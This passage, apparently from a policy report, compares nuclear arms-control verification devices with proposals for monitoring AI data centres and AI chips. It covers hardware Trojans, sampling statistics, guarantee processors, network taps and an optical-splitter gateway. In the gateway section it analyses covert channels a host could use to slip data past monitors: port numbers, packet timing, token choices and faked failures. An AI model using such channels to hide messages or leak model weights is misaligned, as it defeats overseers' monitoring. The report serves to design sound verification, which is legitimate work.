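4. Both sides lock any remaining devices away under joint seal as spares.
5. They test the chosen device together and then use it.

The 1990 rules for nuclear tests used a similar method with the roles reversed. The inspector supplied the equipment, and the host chose which items to use. MacArthur and colleagues also wanted neither side to supply a "black box" or keep secret keys. Today's AI chips would meet neither condition, because only the manufacturer knows the full design and each chip signs its reports with a secret key.

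The random choice works only if the copies stay identical, which means guarding all of them. MacArthur and colleagues warned that this could be cumbersome and expensive. They also noted that a host needs total confidence that no secrets will leak, while an inspector needs only "appropriate" confidence in the reading. In practice, that gives the host the stronger veto, and a data-centre operator would probably also require total confidence that its secrets were safe.

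### Britain and Norway

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so when the two countries began working together in 2007, British experts could not tell the Norwegians anything useful about warheads. In their first full exercise, in June 2009, they got around this by swapping roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", the non-nuclear state inspecting it. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

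Norway and the United Kingdom designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a germanium detector attached to a battery-powered box of ordinary commercial electronics. The box showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red one if it did not, then deleted the data. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before a measurement and could then examine the one removed.

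The barrier correctly identified the cobalt all four times the inspectors used it. The inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the same object through the whole dismantling process. They had put seals marked with glitter in glue on containers and doors, and compared photographs of the seals to check that nobody had replaced one. But some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

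However, the host supplied all the equipment inside the secure area, and the exercise assumed that the inspectors had authenticated it. Their high confidence was in the procedures. The barrier also could not show that the object had ever been a bomb, because a lump of the right material would have turned the light green too. Arms controllers call this the initialisation problem. Inspectors of a data centre would face a similar problem, since even a device that follows a declared training run perfectly cannot show that the declaration was true when the run began.

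A second exercise between the same two countries, in December 2010, went less well. This time Britain was the host, at one of its Atomic Weapons Establishment sites, and its team had instructions to put security first. Britain disclosed too little for the Norwegian inspectors to plan their work. They did not get plans of the building or learn how the containers were made. They left without a full picture of what happened there, and could not work out how to use a radiation detector without the host being able to fool it.

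In 2012 the team moved on to real plutonium, measuring samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples. The team also wrote two versions of the software to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One used a high-level programming language, which needs a compiler, and the other used assembly language, which is much closer to the processor's instructions.

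By 2015, the information barrier could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. But in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments still called it "a research tool" that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. They thought joint design could help create confidence if the parties agreed on everything from the data collected to the details of the software. They also warned that a device designed without a particular treaty in mind might be unusable.

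Britain and Norway are allies, so their project provides little evidence about how rivals would behave. It does suggest that the technical problem would remain even if relations were good, because eight years of cooperation did not produce a device ready for use.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, thought the earlier devices were too complicated for anyone to trust. The American system for the Trilateral Initiative used five computers, and a later one ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt, in Hamburg, and Glaser, in Princeton, built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

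The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 under high magnification, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. Its designers in the 1970s had no reason to plan a backdoor for a warhead detector that nobody had yet thought of. The researchers therefore relied on the chip's age and on both sides being able to examine it, rather than on having the host and the inspector build it together.

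The prototype compares an object with a template, which is a record of the radiation from an item that both sides accept as genuine. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse, and the computer sorts the pulses by energy into 256 channels. It stops after 262,144 pulses, which takes just over two minutes at 2,000 pulses a second. It then merges the channels into 12 wider bands and calculates

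χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

where *Mᵢ* is the number of pulses in band *i* and *Tᵢ* is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 pulses in a band and the object gives 10,100, that band adds only 1 to the total. If the object gives 11,000, the band adds 100, which is enough to reach the limit that Kütt and Glaser chose for their test.

They used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the fake. They compared 150 measurements of each with the template, and the results fell into two clearly separate groups. The program was about 4,000 bytes long and needed less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. Princeton Engineering puts the cost at about $250.

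The experiment did not use plutonium. The host would also have to let the machine hold a template, which is itself secret. The researchers were considering storing the template on punched cards so that both sides could see where the data was.

Some other components are harder to examine. The power supply for the prototype's detector was a ready-made module, though Kütt and Glaser say separate parts could replace it. Somebody could also hide a modern chip inside a 6502's casing. The researchers planned to check for this by comparing high-resolution X-ray images with the known circuit, which is far easier with 4,237 transistors than with the billions in an AI chip.

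### Technology or lack of demand

Kütt and Glaser judged that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Their strict standard required that the host be willing to let the device measure a secret object and that the inspector have high confidence in the result. The Los Alamos demonstration in 2000 met the first condition but, if Glaser's story is representative, left Russian visitors unconvinced. The Sarov demonstration gave the observers better reasons for confidence but did not involve a secret object.

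Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics. There is also a political explanation. No government has had to finish developing an information barrier, because none has faced a choice between accepting an imperfect one and losing a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects were not nuclear. When the Soviet Union and the United States faced a similar choice over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, their experts needed only five days to agree on changes.

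The lack of demand probably explains why no treaty uses one of these devices, since governments have accepted imperfect instruments before. But it does not explain why the Trilateral Initiative, the Russian machine and the British-Norwegian barrier all left inspectors without full confidence in equipment under the host's control. With a treaty at stake, governments might have spent more on solving that problem or decided to accept it.

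Another line of research tries to keep the secret out of the computer. In one Princeton design, the host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead should produce. If the expected count at one point is *T* and the agreed total is *N*, the host loads *N* − *T*. A warhead that adds a count of *M* then gives

(*N* − *T*) + *M* = *N*, if *M* = *T*

Apart from random variation, a genuine warhead produces the same total everywhere, so the inspector can look at the result directly without learning the pattern. But the inspector needs some assurance that the host loaded the right negative. Marleau (2015) stressed in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* that certification and authentication apply to the whole system as well as the hardware. This was an American presentation to a joint meeting with Chinese arms control scientists in Beijing,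 so at least some Chinese specialists know this problem from nuclear arms control.

More recent work has partly avoided the problem by removing the need to measure a warhead. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a practice inspection that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran at a former air defence site in Switzerland. The imaginary treaty required the parties to remove all nuclear weapons from certain storage sites, so the inspectors only had to confirm that the objects they found there were not nuclear. Nicholas reports that the American government is also paying to develop new verification technology and train experts for future agreements.

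### Could an old processor watch a data centre?

It could not keep up with the data. The Apple's processor runs at about a million clock cycles a second and needs around four cycles to read one byte from memory, so it can read at most 250,000 bytes a second. That is plenty for a radiation detector. A single fast network cable in an AI data centre can carry 400 gigabits, or 50 billion bytes, a second. Just reading one second of that traffic would take the processor

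50,000,000,000 / 250,000 = 200,000 seconds

or more than two days, and a large cluster has thousands of such cables. Rerunning even a small part of a training run to check it would be hopeless.

Old electronics could handle slower signals, such as power draw. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load and much less when idle, so a 6502 attached to a power meter could confirm that a hall full of chips was still switched off. Like the Menzingen approach, this checks that something is absent. It would suit an agreement to shut data centres down, but could not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

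Physics also makes nuclear material easier to verify than AI workloads. Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays of the same energies everywhere, and either side can make test samples. But the host of a data centre writes the software that produces the traffic, and can make that traffic look like something else. Before anyone could build an information barrier for AI, the two sides would have to agree on an attribute that the host could not easily fake. The total amount of computing is a more promising candidate than a label such as "dangerous training".

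The time that joint development takes is also a problem. The AVNG experts had provisionally agreed on their technical requirements by 2001, but the demonstration took place eight years later. The plutonium hardly changed in that time, but AI chips change every year or two, so a monitor that depended on the details of a particular chip would be obsolete long before such a project finished.

The simple processor might be more useful for controlling what information leaves the system. In the American system that ran Windows XP, a small 8-bit chip served as the barrier, so only that chip had to be simple enough to check for leaks. A data centre could have a fast modern recorder inside and a 6502 that let out one pass or fail a day. A recorder rigged to leak a 256-bit encryption key through those results would need 256 days, which would do much to reassure the host. The inspector would still have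 to trust the recorder, which would contain the kind of chip that Kütt and Glaser were trying to avoid.

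## Laboratory tests: whether a rival's chip can be inspected

Hobbyists could work out the whole circuit of the Apple IIe's processor, but Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors. If the United States gave Chinese engineers a few H100s to take apart, they would want to know whether the chips matched their design and whether the design contained a backdoor. Researchers have made progress on the first question, though with much smaller and older chips. Most of their experiments don't address the second because the researchers assume the designer is honest.

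Some weapons scientists avoid integrated circuits. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a measuring device that processes its signals with about 500 separate parts instead. Each part is big enough for inspectors to X-ray or test individually, but an AI chip could not be built this way.

### From source description to finished chip

A chip design changes form several times before it becomes silicon. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describe roughly this route:

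1. The designer specifies what the chip should do.
2. Engineers describe the circuit in a language that looks like program code. They often buy some of the blocks from other companies.
3. Software turns this source description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them.
4. More software decides where each gate and wire goes. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of the chip.
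5. A factory, called a foundry, makes the chip from the layout.
6. Other companies package the chip, build it into equipment and deliver it.

A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip, could enter at any of these steps. A purchased design block might have functions its seller didn't disclose, someone at the foundry might alter the layout, or a courier might swap the finished chips. NIST, the American standards agency, says most chip designers now rely on offshore foundries instead of owning factories. Nvidia, for example, relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan.

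Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers have the means to look for one.

Much of the research is written from the point of view of a chip designer that trusts its own engineers and worries about the foundry. A Chinese inspector would worry mainly about the designer, and would have no particular reason to trust a Taiwanese foundry either.

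### Finding altered cells under a microscope

Engineers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one simple logical operation. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), tested whether an electron microscope could reveal changes to these cells. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller parts.

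Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files instead. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four of those places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. The team looking for the differences did not know where they were.

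This team ground and etched away the back of each chip until the cell layer was visible, then took several thousand images. Software matched the images to the layout, checked for working cells where there should have been filler, and compared each remaining cell with a reference cell of the same type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
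| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. An expert could recheck each of the 517 false alarms, so they are not a serious problem. The three misses are more worrying because all were on the newest chip.

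An H100 would be a much bigger job. The part of the 28 nm chip that the team examined covered 0.962 square millimetres, while an H100 covers 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need

36 hours × 814 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours

or about three and a half years. A laboratory with 40 microscopes could finish in about a month. But the H100's parts are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip, so the images would have to be sharper. The calculation also covers only the layer with the cells, and not the many layers of wiring above it.

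The team also had the chip's design files, which a Chinese laboratory would lack. According to *COVERT* (2026), existing methods of finding Trojans need a chip known to be clean, access to the design, or changes to the design that make checking easier. Someone who buys a chip on the open market has none of these. Chinese engineers could still compare H100s with one another to find one that differs, but this would not reveal a backdoor present in all of them.

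### Cells that look alike

The misses at 28 nm could have been due to poor images or to cells that really do look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out. They compared the positions of the vias, which are tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots. To reduce noise, they combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell. They then scored each pair of types:

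difference = 1 − (matching vias / all vias in both cells)

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the two patterns are the same.

With this method, they found all the replaced cells from the 2023 test:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Found in 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
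| False alarms in 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The exception is the 65 nm chip, where the software mistook bright blemishes in the images for vias. The first team had also already published the images and the altered files, so the test was not blind and the new result is a little less impressive than it looks.

Much less encouragingly, Dorschel and colleagues also found that each of the four chips had pairs of cell types that do different things but look almost or exactly the same in the images. Most of these pairs are logical opposites. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with a score of 0, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.03.

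The 2023 team had chosen its replacements at random, but a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. To show that this matters, Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor. The changes would not have shown up in images like these.

Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells become more alike as they shrink. The average score fell from between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older generations to 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues had only one 28 nm chip, but they expect the problem to get worse in newer chips. If they are right, the H100, which is several generations newer, would be even harder to inspect.

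They also limited the attacker to swapping one standard cell for another. More expensive imaging or electrical tests might catch some swaps that their method misses. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with no such limits. A government with a foundry's help would be fairly close to that kind of attacker.

Designers can avoid the problem of look-alike cells by leaving them out. At 28 nm, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, which made the test design only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An agreement could require this of any new chip used for verification. It would not help with chips already in data centres, and it depends on the designer wanting inspectors to succeed.

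In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7 nm layouts against Trojans, but even their best layouts had some weaknesses an attacker could use.

### The 2026 survey

The broadest recent review is *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It considers threats from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to design monitoring equipment that does not need a processor both sides trust. It adds that nobody can patch flaws introduced at these stages once the chips are in use.

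Ilhan and colleagues recommend using several techniques together, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. This works best if the techniques miss different Trojans. If imaging and electrical tests each caught half of all Trojans, and their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch three-quarters. But a capable builder would know about both tests and look for a change that passed them.

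They also suggest having neutral third parties do the checking. Nvidia might show its layouts to a neutral laboratory, though it would never show them to a Chinese one. China would then have to believe the laboratory, and finding one that both governments trusted would be about as hard as finding a neutral operator for location servers.

### What a random sample can prove

Grinding down a chip destroys it, so the engineers can never use the chip they examined. Non-destructive X-ray methods might one day change this, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes them as at an early stage. Until they improve, the paper recommends choosing chips at random and destroying them to inspect them, much as the 1990 nuclear test rules let the host take one set of equipment apart. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity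 at Scale* (2026) notes that laboratories usually examine only small samples or suspect parts this way, because it takes time, equipment and expertise.

The earlier example of 300 chips out of 10,000 assumed that the examiners would recognise every doctored chip they saw. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which is about finding nuclear weapons hidden on satellites, allows for inspections that miss. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips is doctored, the laboratory destroys *k* of them, and it recognises a doctored chip with probability κ. If the sample is a small part of the total, the chance of finding at least one is

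1 − (1 − κ*p*)^*k*

If the laboratory could manage only 20 chips, the results would be:

| Doctored chips out of 10,000 | Laboratory always recognises them | Laboratory recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 64% |

A small sample will probably catch widespread tampering but will almost certainly miss a single doctored chip. If ten of 10,000 chips were doctored, a laboratory that recognized every doctored chip it examined would still have to destroy about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $78 million.

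This matters more to a host than to an inspector. To hide a training run on a tenth of the chips in Virginia, an American company would need about 1,000 chips to report falsely, and Chinese inspectors would have a good chance of catching one in a sample of 20. But a spy in the Guizhou data centre might need only one chip, if it handled the right data.

The satellite study also notes that inspections work partly by deterrence. A builder who valued the agreement might not want to take even an 18% risk of being caught. If the laboratory destroyed another 20 chips every year, that risk would grow to 63% after five years.

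The right-hand column of the table is optimistic in assuming that a laboratory that misses a Trojan in one chip might still notice it in the next. If the laboratory missed the Trojan because two cells look identical, it would miss the same change in every chip, however many it destroyed.

### A flaw in the approved design

The sample can show only that the chips match their design. If the design contained a backdoor, the laboratory could destroy all 10,000 chips and still find nothing wrong. Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines would have passed this kind of test, because the company built them to the NSA's design.

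Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take this problem seriously because they assume that a rival may not trust the designer. Their overview, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outlines a longer check in which the designer first discloses the source description. The inspectors then remove the layers of some randomly chosen chips one at a time, scan each layer and reconstruct the circuit. They check that this circuit matches the source description, and finally look for backdoors in the description itself.

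Engineers already reverse-engineer chips in patent disputes and to find out why parts have failed. But Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against its source description as an open research problem. Inspectors could instead rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout. However, the software may give a different result each time, a problem British evaluators also had when compiling Huawei's code. Running it for a single modern design can also occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

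Speed is less of an obstacle. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could work on different layers at the same time, using separate copies of the chip. They could also scan only the small part of the chip that handles security. At the 2023 team's speed, scanning one square millimetre of one layer would take about a day and a half.

Even after a perfect match, the inspectors still have a long source description to read. For a small block, they might use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit always has some property, such as never sending its secret key to an output. This takes a lot of skilled work, though Baker and colleagues think AI could make it cheaper. It also covers only the properties that someone thought to check.

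The designer would first have to hand over the source description. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be a smaller loss than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology. That argument is unlikely to persuade the US Commerce Department, which is trying to keep the rest from China.

### Open designs

Some security hardware already has a public design. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a root of trust. The non-profit company lowRISC, based in Cambridge, England, manages the project. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor that Dorschel and colleagues altered in their test. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open-source block that manufacturers build into larger chips, such as data-centre processors.

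With open designs, Chinese engineers could look for backdoors without the cooperation of Nvidia or the US government, and a Chinese company could make its own version. The designs are small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, and people outside both governments can also look for mistakes.

But the finished chip still has to match its public design. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* raises several questions about checking open hardware, including what blueprint to compare the chip with and whether anyone can trust the keys inside it. Inspectors need a layout for the comparison, and the public source description is not one. A foundry's cell designs are usually confidential, and even the 2023 team published only a reduced version of its design files. The keys are hard to trust because a microscope may show where a chip stores its secret key but not whether the manufacturer kept a copy.

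Caliptra also has a weakness for this purpose because the rest of the chip is closed. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. The chip might contain a working copy of the public design while another circuit actually performed its functions. Inspectors would therefore have to trace how the block connects to everything else, which would involve much of the work they hoped to avoid.

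A separate OpenTitan chip in a simple monitoring device would be easier to check because it would have fewer connections. The OpenTitan chip could prove which software the monitor was running, but it could not inspect the inside of the AI chips.

### Doubts about the signatures

Inspectors also have reason for doubt, because researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation. Some of these weaknesses are in the silicon, so a software update can't fix them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

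Every attestation report also depends on its signature being mathematically hard to forge. Anyone who could forge signatures without the secret key could fake a report, no matter who held the key or how well the chip protected it.

Spies have done something like this before. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spyware aimed mainly at computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It posed as a genuine Windows update using a forged Microsoft certificate. Flame's makers forged the certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an outdated hash function, with a variant of a known attack that cryptographers had not seen before. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

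Quantum computers are also a threat, because a large enough one could be used to forge most of the signatures now in use. In 2022 the NSA told operators of American national security systems to prepare to switch to methods that resist such attacks, and in August 2024 NIST published standards for new signatures.

None of this shows that anyone can forge the signatures on AI chips today. Beijing would naturally wonder which signatures Washington can forge, though this is an inference, not a position Chinese officials are known to have taken. The American government may know about weaknesses that China does not, and the NSA has rigged foreign cipher machines before. American officials could wonder the same about China, whose cryptographers may have made unpublished discoveries.

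The two sides could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures on every report, made with different methods, so that a forger would have to break both. If they paired China's SM2 with one of the elliptic-curve signatures common in Western products, one discovery might break both, because they depend on the same kind of mathematical problem. It would be safer to pair either one with a signature based only on hash functions, which depends on quite different mathematics.

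## Designs for AI data centres that both sides could accept

No laboratory can yet show that a modern AI chip is free of backdoors, so engineers have been looking for arrangements that do not depend on such proof. There are four main designs, and an agreement could combine them:

| Design | Who builds it | Who must trust it | What the inspector receives | What it can check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
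| Security processor beside each AI chip | A joint project, or each side builds one of a pair | Both sides | Agreed statements, such as "below the limit" | How much computing the chips did, and for what | No working prototype |
| Vetted network taps and sensors | Either side, to a shared open design | Both sides | Results of a confidential analysis | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Some parts exist, but the analysis is unfinished |
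| Separate equipment joined by optical splitters | Each side builds its own | Each side trusts only its own | Fingerprints of the traffic | Whether the host can account for what left the cluster | Design and software simulation |
| Guarded facility for recomputation | The inspector supplies the computers and the host guards the building | Each side trusts its own part | Pass or fail | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Laboratory results, including exact emulation of one small model |

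### A jointly governed processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", which all data going to or from the chip would pass through. It is the first of three reports on this idea that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned in 2025. The processor could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total was below the agreed limit, without giving the exact figure. If someone broke into the enclosure, a circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers want to keep this circuit apart from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

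The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, want the whole design to be open source, so that every party can check it. They would let the rules change only if a quorum of the parties approved. (Ammann also helped to write the first report.)

Sharing control does not remove the danger of an off-switch. Under one option in the first report, the processor would stop the AI chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. If both governments had to sign each update, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report, propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback. It would be simpler to let the processor report but never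 block the chip, which the first report also allows. As that report points out, this would give states no new power of coercion.

Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways to produce a processor that rivals would trust. Experts from both sides could review an existing design, or they could develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't work together, each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification, and every device would contain one of each. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

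Pairing an American processor with a Chinese one would protect secrets well, because if the American processor added stolen data to its output, the Chinese processor's output would not match. But either builder could trigger the lock by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the lock is another off-switch. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

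They would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices thoroughly. If someone had doctored 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single doctored device would almost certainly go undetected, so Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random. A builder who slipped a doctored device into the supply could not then direct it to a particular customer, such as a data centre in Guizhou.

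The biggest weakness is that nobody has built any of this to the standard a treaty would need. The first report expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but predicts that strong physical security will take several years and that early versions will compromise on it.

### Taps and sensors that both sides have vetted

Baker and colleagues see a basic conflict in asking one chip both to run AI and to check it, because buyers want speed and new models quickly, while security takes time. A separate device can be slower and simpler, and engineers can add it to chips that are already in use. Their plan has six layers:

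1. Security features inside the AI chips.
2. Network taps on the links between the chips.
3. Sensors that measure power use, temperature and similar signals.
4. Programmes for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Each country's own intelligence work.

Each layer should be able to expose large-scale cheating on its own. That would help rivals a good deal, because a backdoor in the taps would not make the interviews less reliable.

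Both countries would use the same simple, open design for the taps and sensors. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart, much as the 1990 nuclear test rules allowed. It would also physically limit how much data the devices could send. The inspector would buy from suppliers it trusted, seal the devices in cases that show tampering, and check some of them again later.

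The sensors support a kind of bookkeeping. Power meters show roughly how much computing the chips did, and the inspector works out whether the declared jobs account for all of it. The estimate cannot be exact. Suppose that it could be wrong by 5%, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), a site with 100,000 chips could hide

0.05 × 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

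which is more than half the amount needed to break a limit of 10²⁶. A site with 10,000 chips could hide only a tenth as much. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

To capture all traffic, the taps would have to reach the links between individual chips, which are proprietary and sometimes inside the same package as the chip. The strongest version might need one device per chip, or millions in all. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could start with one device per server rack and accept a wider margin of error. The taps would also be useless on encrypted links unless the host shared the keys.

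Another option is to limit the traffic instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving groups of, for example, 128 chips fast connections within the group but a slow connection to everything else. Suppose the slow connection carries 125 megabytes a second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token needs 200 bytes, the group sends about 51 megabytes a second, so it can serve customers normally. But to train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, it would have to exchange about 2 terabytes at a time, which would take almost four and a half hours. Ordinary training makes such exchanges several times a minute.

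A limit on data exchanges between computers would appeal to a host because the inspector learns nothing about its code. However, newer training methods need far fewer exchanges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A limit that works today might therefore fail in a few years.

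The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so hundreds of people would once have had to stay silent to keep a project of that scale secret. Baker and colleagues warn that this number will fall as AI does more of the engineering. Americans may also doubt that a Chinese engineer would dare to report a violation. The proposed remedy is for inspectors to meet staff privately and regularly, so that nobody stands out by asking for a meeting.

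### Separate equipment on the same fibre

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway between the AI chips and the outside world that does not need a processor both sides trust. Wherever both sides need to see a signal, a passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre into two copies. The splitter has no electronics, so it cannot be programmed.

The gateway is meant to catch a host that does forbidden work and sends the results out of the building in disguise. If the data centre were in Virginia, Chinese inspectors would keep a fingerprint of everything that left and later ask the Americans to account for a random sample. Suppose that a customer has asked an AI model a question. A packet, one of the small blocks of data that carry the answer, would go through the following steps:

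1. Before the packet arrives, an American computer and a Chinese computer each choose a random number. They commit to their choices, reveal them and combine them, so neither side controls the result.
2. The packet leaves the AI chips unencrypted and enters the gateway.
3. A device called an active warden overwrites any part of the packet's header that the sender could have chosen freely. It uses the shared random numbers for this.
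4. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
5. A Chinese processor computes a hash of the packet's contents, perhaps together with those of other packets.
6. An American device sends the hash to the inspectors, also on a fixed schedule. Splitters on the fibre let each side check what the other has sent.
7. The packet goes on to a machine that encrypts it and sends it to the customer.

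Overwriting the header stops a computer from hiding a message in its choice of port numbers. A computer normally picks a port number for each connection, and a choice between port 5000 and port 5001 could carry one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that would add up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the warden controls the timing.

The Chinese processor sees the customer's answer unencrypted, which would alarm any host. But it is allowed to send out only hashes, and the Americans can compute the same hashes from their own copy of the data. Each hash has only one correct value, so the Chinese builder could not vary it to hide stolen information. The Chinese inspectors can also check that the warden used the agreed random numbers and that the American device did not alter the hashes.

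A hash can still reveal the data behind it if that data is easy to guess. An AI model picks each token from a list of about 200,000, so an inspector could hash every possibility and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. For each one, the host has to produce the original data and show, in a guarded facility, that the declared work really gives that result. As with a sample of chips, if a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

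1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, so inspectors can catch regular cheating with relatively few checks even at a large one. But if only one record in a million were false, they would need 3.2 million checks for the same chance.

**The largest leak that remains is in the answers themselves.** A model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a dishonest host could use those choices to spell out a message. Rerunning the work exposes most of this, but small rounding differences still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the host could leak

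200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer. A host that faked hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues reply that exact recomputation could remove most of the larger leak.

The gateway also cannot stop people from moving data by hidden radio or on a disk in a pocket, so someone has to guard the whole site. It is designed for data centres that serve customers, and it would not stop a host from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building. Taps for the cluster's internal network, which are still in development, might detect that.

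Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. But most of the parts exist. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of programmable network taps to record the exact time of trades. Such taps use chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so a factory would find it hard to plant a backdoor in those circuits.

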